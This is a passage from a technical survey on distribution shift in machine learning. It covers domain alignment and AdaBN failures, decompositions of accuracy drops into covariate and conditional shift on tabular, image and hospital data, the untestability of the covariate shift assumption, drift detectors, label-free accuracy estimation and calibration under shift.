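1. Training inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with the label 1 above −½. Deployment inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with the label 1 below 1½.
2. The rule "1 between −½ and 1½" is perfect in both places, so λ is 0.
3. A representation adds 1 to every negative input and subtracts 1 from every positive one. Both distributions are now uniform between 0 and 1.
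4. Training points now have the label 1 above ½, and deployment points have it below ½.

Any rule that uses this representation is right in one environment for exactly the represented values it gets wrong in the other. Its two error rates therefore add up to 100%, and λ has risen from 0 to 1.

Alignment also causes errors whenever the share of each label differs between training and deployment. Suppose 10% of patients have flu at the hospital and 50% in the town. If the representations have the same distribution in both places, any classifier that uses them predicts flu equally often in both. The true shares differ by 40 points, so the two error rates must add up to at least 40%. Zhao and colleagues prove a bound that also covers imperfect alignment:

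$$R_{tr}+R_{dep}\ge\tfrac12\left(d_{JS}(Y)-d_{JS}(Z)\right)^2$$

The bound holds when d_JS(Y) is at least d_JS(Z), where d_JS(Y) and d_JS(Z) are the Jensen–Shannon distances between training and deployment for the labels and the representations, respectively. For the flu example with perfect alignment, the bound guarantees only about 7%, so the simpler argument is much stronger there. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that aligning representations while minimising training error is "fundamentally flawed" when label proportions differ. Label proportions can also differ under covariate shift, as they did after the smoking ban.

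Zhao and colleagues got results consistent with the theory when they trained DANNs to transfer between three collections of digit images in which the ten digits were not equally common. Deployment accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations, then gradually fell while training accuracy kept improving. The collections also differ in other ways, so unequal label proportions may not explain the whole decline.

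Johansson and colleagues varied the proportions of digits directly by keeping all ten in training and removing more and more of them from deployment. When both sets were plain digits, the deployment data contained nothing that the training data lacked, so ordinary training should have been enough. DANN got steadily worse as they removed digits. When the deployment digits had photographs behind them, DANN helped when few digits were missing but eventually did no better than ordinary training.

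Keeping DANN's representations and refitting only the final prediction step with deployment labels restored accuracy almost to the level of a network trained entirely on deployment labels. The representations therefore still contained the information needed to recognise the digits, but they no longer related to the labels in the way DANN had learned in training.

Even without alignment, a stable relationship between the original inputs and outcomes does not guarantee that one model can predict well in both environments. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) study models that translate a trained network's features into readable concepts, such as a bird's "yellow belly". Developers often learn the translation on one image collection and use it on another. Schmalwasser and colleagues assume that the probability of each concept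 given the image is the same in both collections, and infer that λ is negligible. For that inference to hold, the features must also preserve whatever in the image determines the concept, and a single translation in the hypothesis class must work well on both collections.

### Aligning a network after training

A simpler kind of alignment keeps the trained weights unchanged. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each feature by its mean and variance. Adaptive batch normalisation (AdaBN) recomputes these means and variances from unlabelled deployment images. In *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, Burns and Steinhardt (2021) tested AdaBN on the standard image classifiers of the time.

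| Deployment images | Accuracy without AdaBN | With AdaBN |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with noise, blur and similar corruptions | 72.3% | 83.6% |
| ImageNet with such corruptions | 38.1% | 46.9% |
| ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of ImageNet | 63.2% | 60.9% |
| CIFAR-10 with a black border | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| TinyImageNet with a black border | 22.6% | 11.8% |

The border replaced the outer part of every image and left the middle quarter of its area unchanged. This lowered the average brightness, so AdaBN rescaled the whole image, including the unchanged middle. AdaBN lowered accuracy on ImageNetV2 because the network had trained on randomly cropped images, while AdaBN used uncropped ones. With the same cropping, accuracy was 63.8%, slightly above the original.

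Burns and Steinhardt also explain how AdaBN can increase the error rate when label proportions change. If two equally common classes have normally distributed feature values with variance 1 and means of −2 and 2, classifying by sign is wrong 2.3% of the time. If the lower class grows to seven eighths of deployment inputs, the error stays at 2.3%, but the overall mean falls from 0 to −1.5. AdaBN moves the overall mean back to 0, which shifts the lower class's mean to −0.5 and raises the error to 27%.

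On corrupted CIFAR-10 images from a single class, AdaBN's accuracy fell below 50%. Accuracy stayed high when Burns and Steinhardt left the last 16 of the network's 37 normalisation layers unchanged. Early layers mostly respond to edges and colours, which vary less between classes, so a change in their averages more likely comes from image quality than from the mix of classes.

### Selection, measurement, labels and policy

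Selection that depends on the outcome changes P(Y|X) before deployment, as in the credit scoring example. Suppose 10% of patients with a given input develop complications, and the hospital learns the outcome only for patients who return for a check-up. If 90% of those with complications return and 50% of the others do, then 54 of every 100 patients return, and 9 of those 54, or 17%, have complications. A model trained on these records overstates the risk for the town's patients, even if they are identical to the hospital's. Schölkopf and colleagues note that Amos Storkey had already described this kind of selection, in which entry into the dataset depends on an effect of the outcome.

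When measurement changes, the same recorded value can mean something different. Burns and Steinhardt imagine that every image becomes greener, for a classifier that treats green as evidence of a frog. A moderately green image used to suggest a frog, but now it isn't evidence either way. AdaBN works here because it subtracts the extra green and restores the old relationship. But the average greenness alone can't distinguish this change from an increase in the number of frogs, which would also raise the average. In that case, the same subtraction would hide some of the frogs.

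The labels can change while the inputs and the world stay the same. If a clinic lowers its threshold for high blood pressure from 140 to 130, every patient at 135 goes from a negative label to a positive one. Changing the annotator has a similar effect. Developers of the concept models above sometimes replace human annotators with a model that handles both images and text. Schmalwasser and colleagues point out that random labelling mistakes can cancel out, but consistent ones do not. If the labelling model marks "clouds" whenever it marks "sky", the system trained on those labels learns to report clouds even when the sky is clear.

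Treatments and policies change how inputs relate to outcomes. If a new drug halves the risk of complications, a model trained on older records predicts twice the true risk for everyone who takes it. Reddy and colleagues give the example of predicting which American households receive food stamps, which help people on low incomes buy food. Eligibility rules differ between states, so two households with the same income and size can have different outcomes. People may also adapt to the model's predictions, as the loan applicants did when they all bought Oxford shoes.

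Adding the state to the food stamp model's covariates would keep the covariate shift assumption from failing, because no input from one state ever occurs in another. For the same reason, however, there would be no overlap, and the training data would provide no information about the new state. Income as a percentage of the state's eligibility limit would be a more useful covariate. Households just below the limit exist in every state, and if the limit is the main difference between the states' rules, their chances of receiving the benefit should be similar across states.

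## How often the assumption holds in measured shifts

A model's accuracy can fall in a new environment because the mix of inputs changed, because the relationship between inputs and labels changed (conditional shift), or both. With some labeled data from deployment, one can estimate how much of the drop came from each. In the largest set of such estimates, which comes from tabular data, conditional shift accounts for most of the drop.

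### Splitting a drop in performance

The model's expected loss at input x is r_tr(x) under the training distribution of labels given x, and r_dep(x) under the deployment distribution of labels given x. Under covariate shift the two are equal, and the entire drop in performance comes from changes in how often each input occurs. Comparing them at the same inputs measures conditional shift, but the result depends on which inputs are included in the average.

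Suppose the hospital's model makes errors on 5% of young and 30% of old patients at the hospital, as before, but on 10% and 40% in the town. The overall error rises 23.5 points, from 7.5% to 31%. The increase within each age group averages 5.5 points over the hospital's patients and 8.5 points over the town's. If the town also has patients over 90 and the hospital has none, the hospital error rate r_tr is undefined for them, and so is the second average.

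Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, make the comparison on a shared distribution, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both places:

$$s(x)\propto\frac{p_{tr}(x)\,p_{dep}(x)}{p_{tr}(x)+p_{dep}(x)}$$

The drop is then the sum of three terms:

$$
\begin{aligned}
R_{dep}(h)-R_{tr}(h)=\;&\mathbb{E}_{s}[r_{tr}]-\mathbb{E}_{tr}[r_{tr}] && \text{(harder inputs are more common)}\\
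&+\mathbb{E}_{s}[r_{dep}-r_{tr}] && \text{(the conditional has changed)}\\
&+\mathbb{E}_{dep}[r_{dep}]-\mathbb{E}_{s}[r_{dep}] && \text{(inputs are rare or absent in training)}
\end{aligned}
$$

For the hospital, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Pool equal numbers of patients from the hospital and the town, and train a classifier to estimate π(x), the probability that a patient with input x came from the town. It is 0.25 for the young and 0.875 for the old.
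2. Give each labelled hospital patient the weight π(x) and each labelled town patient the weight 1 − π(x). Both weighted samples are now 72% young and 28% old.
3. Compute the model's error in each weighted sample. It is 12.0% with the hospital's outcomes and 18.4% with the town's.
4. Put these between the two original error rates, which gives 7.5%, 12.0%, 18.4% and 31.0%. The successive differences are the three terms: 4.5, 6.4 and 12.6 points.

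Conditional shift therefore accounts for 6.4 of the 23.5 points, or 27%. Before rescaling, no weight can exceed 1, so a few rare patients cannot dominate the estimate as they can with ordinary importance weights. The method requires only enough deployment labels to evaluate the model, far fewer than training a new one would take.

The second term can understate conditional shift because the third term uses the town's error rates and so includes some of their increase. With the hospital's error rates, the third term would be 10.5 points instead of 12.6. The second term also measures a change in loss, not in the conditional. If errors become more frequent for some patients and less frequent for others, the changes can cancel, so a value of zero doesn't confirm the covariate shift assumption. The shared distribution can also be defined in other ways, but Cai and colleagues found that the choice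 had little effect on their qualitative conclusions.

The method was checked on census data, with models that predict whether a person has a job. Each shift was constructed for the test, so the correct answer was known in advance.

| Training data → deployment data | Harder inputs more common | Changed conditional | Inputs rare or absent in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia → Maryland, without education as a covariate | 0.8 points | 6.3 | 1.4 |
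| Only people aged 25 or under → everyone | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Too many people aged 25 or under → everyone | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

In each case, the remedy chosen based on the split also improved accuracy. People in Maryland have more education on average, and adding education to the covariates raised accuracy there from 61% to 70%. New data from all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73% for the model trained only on young people. Where the training data included older people but underrepresented them, reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

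### Evidence from tabular benchmarks

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this method to shifts between places and years. Three of their five datasets come from an American census survey and two from traffic records. They trained 22 algorithms with 200 configurations each, and used the best configuration of XGBoost to split the drop. They picked seven settings to illustrate the range of results:

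| Task | Training → deployment | Drop in accuracy | Share from conditional shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income over $50,000 | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Change of address | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severe traffic accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
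| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income over $50,000 | Younger → older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The last setting is artificial. Liu and colleagues resampled Californians by age because conditional shift dominated nearly all the natural shifts.

They also report results for 169 pairs of training and deployment distributions in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. Conditional shift accounted for over half the drop in 87.2% of pairs and over 60% of it in 70.2%. Elsewhere in the paper, they say the shift was "primarily" conditional in 80% of pairs. Neither 87.2% nor 70.2% of 169 is a whole number, so those two figures may refer to a different set of pairs. By any of these figures, conditional shift was the larger cause of the drop in a clear majority of pairs.

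The R² column shows how well a configuration's accuracy on the training distribution predicted its accuracy in deployment. Earlier studies, mostly on images, found a strong linear relationship between the two, known as "accuracy on the line". Here the relationship was fairly strong in the two settings where changed inputs dominated and weaker in the other five. But the share of conditional shift does not determine how strong the relationship is, because the taxi setting had a larger share than the accident setting and also a much higher R².

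The ranking of methods also changed from setting to setting. Tree ensembles such as XGBoost were competitive in six of the seven settings, but they lost about as much accuracy in deployment as other methods. Distributionally robust methods, which train for the worst case within a chosen set of distributions, did well in three settings and poorly in the rest. For the move from California to Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues tried three ways of choosing a configuration from training data, with little difference in results. Choosing with labelled data from Puerto Rico instead improved both kinds of method substantially.

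*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, last revised in August 2025) is an enlarged version of the study that covers eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Conditional shift was still the most common kind, and robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and the choice of hyperparameters mattered more than the set of distributions that a robust method guarded against. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) uses the same decomposition to study a newer tabular foundation model.

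Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, paired each of 51 regions with each of the other 50 for the three census tasks, which gives 2,550 pairs per task and 7,650 in all. They wrote each person's record as text, used a language model to turn the text into a list of numbers, and trained a small neural network on those numbers. They then fine-tuned the network on 32 labelled examples from the deployment region.

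On the health insurance task, fine-tuning raised performance by an average of 1.2 points over all 2,550 pairs and 5.4 points over the 500 worst pairs. The gain was larger where the decomposition had found more conditional shift, which supports the decomposition, because new labels should help most where the old ones are misleading. Adding Wikipedia text about each state's economy raised performance by another 1.4 points on average, so general knowledge about a place can supply some of the information missing from the covariates. Even the version without fine-tuning used 32 deployment labels to choose its hyperparameters.

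*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) covers 15 tasks from education, finance, public policy and medicine. The accuracy of a well-tuned tree ensemble fell by as little as 1.25 points when predicting income in a new region, and by as much as 34.5 points when predicting whether pupils at a new school would answer the next question correctly. None of the 19 methods tested consistently beat the standard ones.

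Gardner and colleagues found a linear relationship between accuracy in training and in deployment, with a correlation of 0.81. This doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues, because the correlation pools all the tasks, and a task that is easy in one environment tends to be easy in another. Someone choosing a model needs the relationship to hold within a single task and a single change of environment. Training accuracy and the change in label proportions together explained 99% of the variation in deployment accuracy, but this doesn't identify the type of shift, because label proportions can change under any type.

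### Why the share is not a failure rate

Liu and colleagues calculated the 80% share only among pairs with a drop of more than 8 points, so it is not the rate at which the covariate shift assumption fails across all deployments. A threshold like this can overrepresent one kind of shift. Suppose that in 900 of 1,000 deployments only the inputs change and accuracy falls by 3 points, while in the other 100 the conditional changes and accuracy falls by 12. Every drop of more than 8 points would then involve conditional shift, although it occurred in only 10% of deployments.

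Gardner and colleagues also selected their tasks for having a statistically significant gap. Shifts between regions can be much milder than the one from California to Puerto Rico, as their income task shows. In each of five older tabular benchmarks, Liu and colleagues trained models on the largest demographic group, such as white men, and tested them on the smallest, such as non-white women. The models' error rates were close to the best achievable for the smaller group, which suggests that the conditional distribution was much the same for both groups.

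The number of pairs also overstates the independent evidence. In Zeng and colleagues' study, each region appears in 100 of the 2,550 pairs for a task, so one unusual region affects many results. All 7,650 pairs come from one survey, which also supplied three of the five datasets in the earlier study. The two research teams also overlap. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark covers only economic and transport data, and that medical data may show different types of shift.

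### Testing the missing-covariate explanation

Liu and colleagues conjecture that conditional shift is common in tabular data because tables leave out factors that matter. To test this for the move from California to Puerto Rico, they fitted one model to each place, using the shared distribution, and looked for groups of people on whom the two models disagreed most. These were largely university graduates in fields such as management, business and education. Because such jobs depend on communication and Puerto Rico is mainly Spanish-speaking, they added each person's English proficiency from the survey to the covariates. This reduced the drop in accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1.

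The same covariate did not significantly improve the Californian model's performance in South Dakota. A covariate that stabilises the conditional distribution between one pair of places may therefore not help with another pair. The researchers also found that 250 labelled examples from the group with the most disagreement improved accuracy in Puerto Rico more than 250 chosen at random.

Nastl and Hardt found that models do better with every covariate than with causes alone on 16 tabular datasets, in both the old and the new environments. This result, which Reddy and colleagues set out to explain, is broader but less direct evidence. If a hidden factor U influences both the covariates and the outcome, and its distribution differs between environments, then P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) can all change. Only P(X,Y|U) stays the same, and estimating it requires observing U.

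Reddy and colleagues measure conditional shift by the mutual information I(Y;E|X), which is how much knowing the environment E helps predict Y when X is already known. It is zero if P(Y|X) is the same in every environment. In the earlier example of unrecorded kidney disease, it is about 0.1 bits if half the patients come from each place.

They also prove that, when hidden factors shift, the best predictions use relationships specific to each environment. A method that keeps only what is constant across environments discards these relationships, which would explain why ordinary training often matches methods designed for transfer. But extra covariates can improve predictions even without a hidden factor, because they are informative. The English proficiency result is stronger evidence, though only for one case, because it shows how adding a specific missing covariate affects the drop.

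### Images and video

Zeng and colleagues argue that changes in the inputs dominate in computer vision because good human labels are consistent from one image to another. Liu and colleagues add that an image's pixels usually contain most of the information an annotator needs, so strong conditional shift is unlikely unless the labels are very noisy.

Cai and colleagues studied networks that classify land use from satellite images. The networks were trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 or later, which had a different mix of regions. For their measurement, they used features from the network's second-to-last layer instead of raw pixels.

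| Source of the drop | Ordinary training | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Harder features more common | 2.8 points | 0.3 |
| Changed conditional | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| Features rare or absent in training | 4.6 | 1.5 |

With ordinary training, none of the measured drop came from conditional shift on the shared features, though the 4.6 points from unfamiliar features could include some. DANN, which aligns the features of training and deployment images, reduced the drop from changed features. But the drop from conditional shift grew by nearly as much, so the total was almost the same. This result on real images parallels the theoretical failure of alignment described earlier.

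Labels are less dependable when categories overlap. *Ego4OOD* (Vaseqi and Clark, 2026) examines Argo1M, a collection of about a million clips from cameras people wore during everyday activities. Argo1M's labels are 60 verbs, and several can describe the same movement. For example, one clip of someone tearing open a sachet is labelled "tear" and another "open". The best methods reached only 24.9% accuracy, against 11.6% by chance. Vaseqi and Clark then built a smaller collection with nine broad categories, such as gardening and food preparation, on which the same methods averaged 55.7%, against 13.5% by chance.

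They present such ambiguity as a source of conditional shift, but it causes a shift only if annotators in one place choose "open" for these clips more often than annotators elsewhere. If annotators everywhere split the clips evenly between "tear" and "open", P(Y|X) would be the same everywhere, and no model could do better than 50% on them. The example clips don't establish that annotators differ by place, and the higher accuracy on the new collection may simply reflect easier categories. The clips do show that label consistency depends on the labelling scheme and can't be assumed for images in general.

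### Hospital records

Models often lose accuracy when hospitals use them on new patients. Cai and colleagues cite a study which found that a sepsis model sold by Epic, a medical records software company, performed "substantially worse" in use than the company had claimed. In TableShift, a model predicting deaths in intensive care lost 6.3 points of accuracy on patients with a different type of insurance from those in its training data. A model predicting readmission of diabetic patients lost 5.9 points on those who had come to the hospital by a different route, and a sepsis model lost 6.1 points on patients with a different length of stay. These figures don't separate the effect of changed inputs from that of a changed relationship between inputs and labels.

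One reason to expect conditional shift in medical records is that doctors decide which tests to order, so a missing result carries information about the patient, and what it means depends on local practice. Suppose that 20% of patients are severely ill, on weekdays and weekends alike. If doctors order a certain blood test on weekdays for 90% of the severely ill patients and 20% of the others, about 3% of untested patients are severely ill. If they order it at weekends for 50% and 10%, the figure rises to about 12%.

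Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, trained models on patients admitted on weekdays and tested them on patients admitted at weekends, using MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records. The models predicted deaths after the first 24 hours from the laboratory tests taken during those hours. Many developers discard the pattern of testing in the hope that their models will transfer better. Jeanselme and colleagues instead trained a network to predict survival together with which of 21 tests doctors would order and when the next tests would take place. It predicted deaths better than models that ignored the testing pattern, and it also transferred better to weekend patients. A comparison within one database cannot settle whether this would hold between hospitals, where staff, equipment and treatment can differ as well.

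## What can be tested without deployment labels

Measuring conditional shift requires outcomes from the deployment environment. A hospital that has just installed its model in a new town has only its own labelled records and unlabelled inputs from the town's patients. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, call the covariate shift assumption "very strong" and "untestable". They consider untestability the bigger problem for safety, because a system can then rely on a false assumption and fail silently. Some of them had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings make highly confident mistakes on noisy speech. A safety check that depends on a trained model, such as a vision system that judges whether a robot's route is clear, can fail in the same way.

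### Two towns with the same data

Take the rule that predicts no complications for anyone, so that its error rate in each age group is the group's complication rate. The hospital's model could be in either of two towns:

| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of old patients | 70% | 70% |
| Error rate, young | 5% | 5% |
| Error rate, old | 30% | 50% |
| True deployment error | 22.5% | 36.5% |
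| Reweighted estimate from hospital records | 22.5% | 22.5% |

The covariate shift assumption is true in Town A and false in Town B, where old patients have complications more often than at the hospital. With n labelled training examples and m unlabelled deployment inputs, the probability of the available data is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_{tr}(x_i,y_i)\;\prod_{j=1}^{m}p_{dep}(x'_j)$$

This expression does not contain the deployment conditional P_dep(Y|X), and everything in it is the same for both towns. Any test computed from the data therefore rejects the assumption equally often in both towns, for any n and m. A test that wrongly rejects in Town A 5% of the time will correctly reject in Town B only 5% of the time, which is no better than rejecting at random at that rate.

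The same argument applies to estimates of the error rate. A method's estimate has the same distribution in both towns, but the true error rates differ by 14 points, so the estimate must be off by at least 7 points on average in at least one town.

More hospital records make a wrong estimate look more certain. With 100,000 records instead of 1,000, the standard error of the reweighted estimate falls from 3.8 points to 0.38, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 21.8% to 23.2%. The bound of Cortes and colleagues then puts the deployment error below about 24%, also with 95% confidence, but the error in Town B is 36.5%.

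*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) applies a similar argument to methods that output a set of possible labels. Without deployment labels, a method has to include a label wherever either of two possible worlds requires it, so its sets are larger than necessary in one of them. More unlabelled inputs don't help. The result is about unrestricted shifts, so guarantees may still be possible under covariate shift, label shift or another assumption that links the training and deployment distributions.

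*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows that two such assumptions can fit the same data and still imply different error rates. In the earlier flu example, 10% of hospital patients have flu, and 90% of patients with flu and 10% of those without it cough. Predicting flu for everyone who coughs is wrong for 10% of the hospital's patients. In the town, half of all patients cough. Under covariate shift, half of the coughing patients and about 1% of the others have flu, as at the hospital, so the error rises to about 26%. Under label shift, half of the town's patients have flu and the error is still 10%.

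Garg and colleagues prove that the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be determined only if the assumptions leave one possible distribution of labels given inputs in deployment. If two remain, a classifier could predict a label that is less likely under the first than under the second wherever the two differ. That classifier would make more mistakes under the first distribution, but the data are consistent with both.

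The label shift assumption is at least partly testable. If 95% of the town coughed, it would have to be false, because only 90% would cough even if everyone had flu. No mix of inputs can refute the covariate shift assumption in this way. Amodei and colleagues make the same point more generally, calling assumptions like label shift "typically more testable".

### Detecting changes in the inputs

Unlabelled data can show whether the inputs themselves have changed. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2023), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the usual procedure:

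1. Reduce each input to a few numbers, such as the class probabilities that the network outputs for it.
2. Compare a reference sample from training with a recent window of deployment inputs, using a two-sample test. The test gives the probability of a difference at least this large if both samples came from the same distribution.
3. Raise an alarm if that probability, the p-value, is below a chosen level such as 5%.

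The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative distributions. It handles one number at a time, so with d numbers per input, a common correction is to report a shift only if the smallest p-value is below 5%/d. Maximum mean discrepancy compares the averages that kernel mean matching tries to equalise. One can also train a domain classifier, like the one used to estimate importance weights, to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. If it does better than chance on held-out inputs, the two distributions differ.

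Bar-Shalom and colleagues propose a method based on the network's confidence. From the reference sample, they compute lower bounds on the share of inputs whose confidence exceeds each of several thresholds. The detector raises an alarm when the shares in a new window fall significantly below these bounds. It is about 100,000 times faster than the best existing method because it doesn't have to go through the reference sample again. It was also more powerful overall in their tests on ImageNet.

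A two-sample test can raise a drift alarm over a harmless shift. Suppose the hospital's model is used in a town where 5% of patients are old, compared with 10% at the hospital, and the error rate for each age group stays the same. With 1,000 patients from each place, the test would almost always raise an alarm, even though the model's overall error falls from 7.5% to 6.25%. Larger samples make such alarms more common. With a million patients from each place, the test would nearly always detect a rise in the share of old patients from 10% to 10.2%, which adds only 0.05 percentage points to the error.

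A detector can also miss a harmful change. Suppose the model has been running in Town A for a year, and the detector compares each month's patients with those of the first month. The town's only rehabilitation clinic then closes, and complications among old patients rise from 30% to 50%. The model's error rises from 22.5% to 36.5%, but the patients' ages are the same as before, so the detector raises alarms no more often than its usual false alarm rate.

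An alarm also doesn't identify the kind of shift, as the flu example showed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists causes of covariate shift such as heavier fog than the designers expected, a camera that starts to produce blurred images, and a temperature module that assumes Celsius when the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit. The temperature fault changes the conditional distribution, because a reading of 40 means a hot day in Celsius and a cold one in Fahrenheit. A detector would probably flag the unusual readings, but reweighting the old data would make no sense.

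Some detectors ignore changes in inputs that the model doesn't use. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) compares how much each covariate contributes to the model's predictions on training data and on new data. This should prevent some alarms about harmless changes. But the contributions depend only on the model and the inputs, so they are the same in Town A and Town B.

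### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Other methods try to estimate the deployment error directly. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), such methods commonly assume that P(Y|X) stays the same. The simplest, average confidence, predicts an accuracy of 85% if a classifier's highest class probability averages 85% on the deployment inputs.

Garg and colleagues propose a variant called average thresholded confidence (ATC):

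1. Take labelled examples held out from the training distribution, and score each by the model's confidence. The score can be the highest class probability or the negative entropy, which is high when the model puts most of its probability on one class.
2. Choose a threshold so that the share of examples scoring below it equals the model's error rate on them.
3. Predict that the deployment error equals the share of deployment inputs scoring below the same threshold.

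If the hospital's model is wrong on 7.5% of held-out patients, the threshold is the score that 7.5% of those patients fall below. If 20% of the town's patients fall below it, the predicted error is 20%. This prediction can be accurate even if the model is right about some patients below the threshold, as long as it is wrong about the same number above it.

Garg and colleagues tested the method on image and text classifiers, using deployment labels only to check the estimates. They first adjusted every model's confidence on held-out training data. The table gives the average distance between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. The importance weights in this comparison depend only on the model's confidence, not on the full input.

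| Deployment data | Average confidence | Importance weights | Disagreement of two networks | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Online comments | 11.0 | 10.8 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| Animals, new subpopulations | 26.1 | 27.0 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subpopulations | 29.9 | 31.5 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC was the most accurate method in every row. It did worst on new subpopulations, where the broad classes stay the same but their members are of kinds absent from training. Overlap is missing there, so there is little evidence to base an estimate on, and an average error of 18 points is too large for most decisions about whether to deploy a model.

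ATC can fail even when the covariate shift assumption and overlap both hold. Garg and colleagues analyse a simple problem in which one feature determines the label and another tends to agree with the label. If the only change is how often the second feature agrees with the label, ATC estimates the error correctly in large samples. If the first feature also loses its most extreme values, ATC can overestimate accuracy. The label still depends on the first feature in the same way, but the relationship between confidence and mistakes has changed.

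*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) improves on the average-confidence estimate by using the label proportions from training as a reference. Most of its estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true error rate. Presumably the method works only if the label proportions in deployment are similar.

The fourth column of the table uses disagreement between two networks that differ only in the randomness of their training. Amodei and colleagues discuss a related idea, which replaces the covariate shift assumption with one about the models' mistakes. Suppose three models sort the same inputs into two classes and make mistakes independently of one another, with error rates below one half. Two of them disagree when exactly one is wrong, so the rate of disagreement D₁₂ between models 1 and 2 satisfies

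$$1-2D_{12}=(1-2e_1)(1-2e_2)$$

The three pairs give three equations, which can be solved for the three error rates without labels. If every pair disagrees on 32% of inputs, each model has an error rate of 20%. But models trained on the same hospital records would probably make many of the same mistakes. In Town B, all three could miss the same additional complications without disagreeing more often than in Town A.

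### Calibration under shift

A model's average confidence equals its accuracy if the model is calibrated on the deployment distribution, meaning that predictions made with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other confidence level. Expected calibration error (ECE), the usual measure of miscalibration, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence.

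A model that is calibrated in training may not be calibrated in deployment, even if the conditional stays the same. Suppose the hospital's model gives every prediction a confidence of 92.5%. It is calibrated at the hospital, where it is right for 92.5% of patients, but overconfident in Town A, where it is right for only 77.5%. A model with a confidence of 95% for young patients and 70% for old ones would be calibrated in both places, because these are its accuracies for each group. In Town B, where it is right for only half of old patients, this second model would also be overconfident for that group.

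Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, correct for the first problem by weighting the examples used for calibration. They estimate the weights from a network's internal features because weights estimated from raw images would vary too much. Their derivation replaces the prediction loss in the reweighting identity with a calibration loss, so it also requires overlap and a stable conditional. For the model with a single confidence level, weighting would lower the confidence to 77.5%, which is right in Town A and 14 points too high in Town B.

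*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was an early large comparison of how calibration changes under shift. It tested image classifiers on CIFAR-10 pictures with 16 kinds of corruption at five intensities. One of the methods was temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a single number fitted on held-out data and calibrates well on the training distribution. For a quarter of the corrupted test sets, the expected calibration error (ECE) was at least 28.8 points for an ordinary network and at least 18.0 points with temperature scaling. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks lowered that threshold to 11.0 points.

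On data about clicks on online adverts, temperature scaling raised the median expected calibration error (ECE) from 9.7 points to 11.3. Ovadia and colleagues created the shift by replacing some of the recorded categories at random. A category then no longer indicates what it did in training, so this shift changes the distribution of clicks given the inputs as well as the distribution of the inputs.

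Recent results for language models are similar, though most concern fairly small open models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the evidence on scale as mixed. Larger models tend to be better calibrated before reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's preferences between answers, but RLHF harms calibration at every size. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports notably poor calibration in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters after training on preferences. These models were chosen for their poor calibration, so they do not show how common the problem is.

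Training a model to state its confidence more accurately helps to some extent on kinds of questions it wasn't trained on. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems, then tested them on other subjects. Calibration improved on difficult science questions and trivia, but the paper concludes that calibration outside the training distribution "remains challenging". *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on easy science questions and reports that its method stayed effective on three other question sets.

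The method that is best calibrated on familiar data may not be best on new data. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) estimates confidence from how much a model's answers agree. When the calibration and test questions were in different languages, its expected calibration error was 8 points, compared with 14 for the model's token probabilities. But a variant that did well without a shift did worse than the raw token probabilities when the type of mathematics problem changed. All these experiments measured calibration using correct answers to the new questions, and a developer usually lacks those answers at deployment.

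### How many deployment labels are enough

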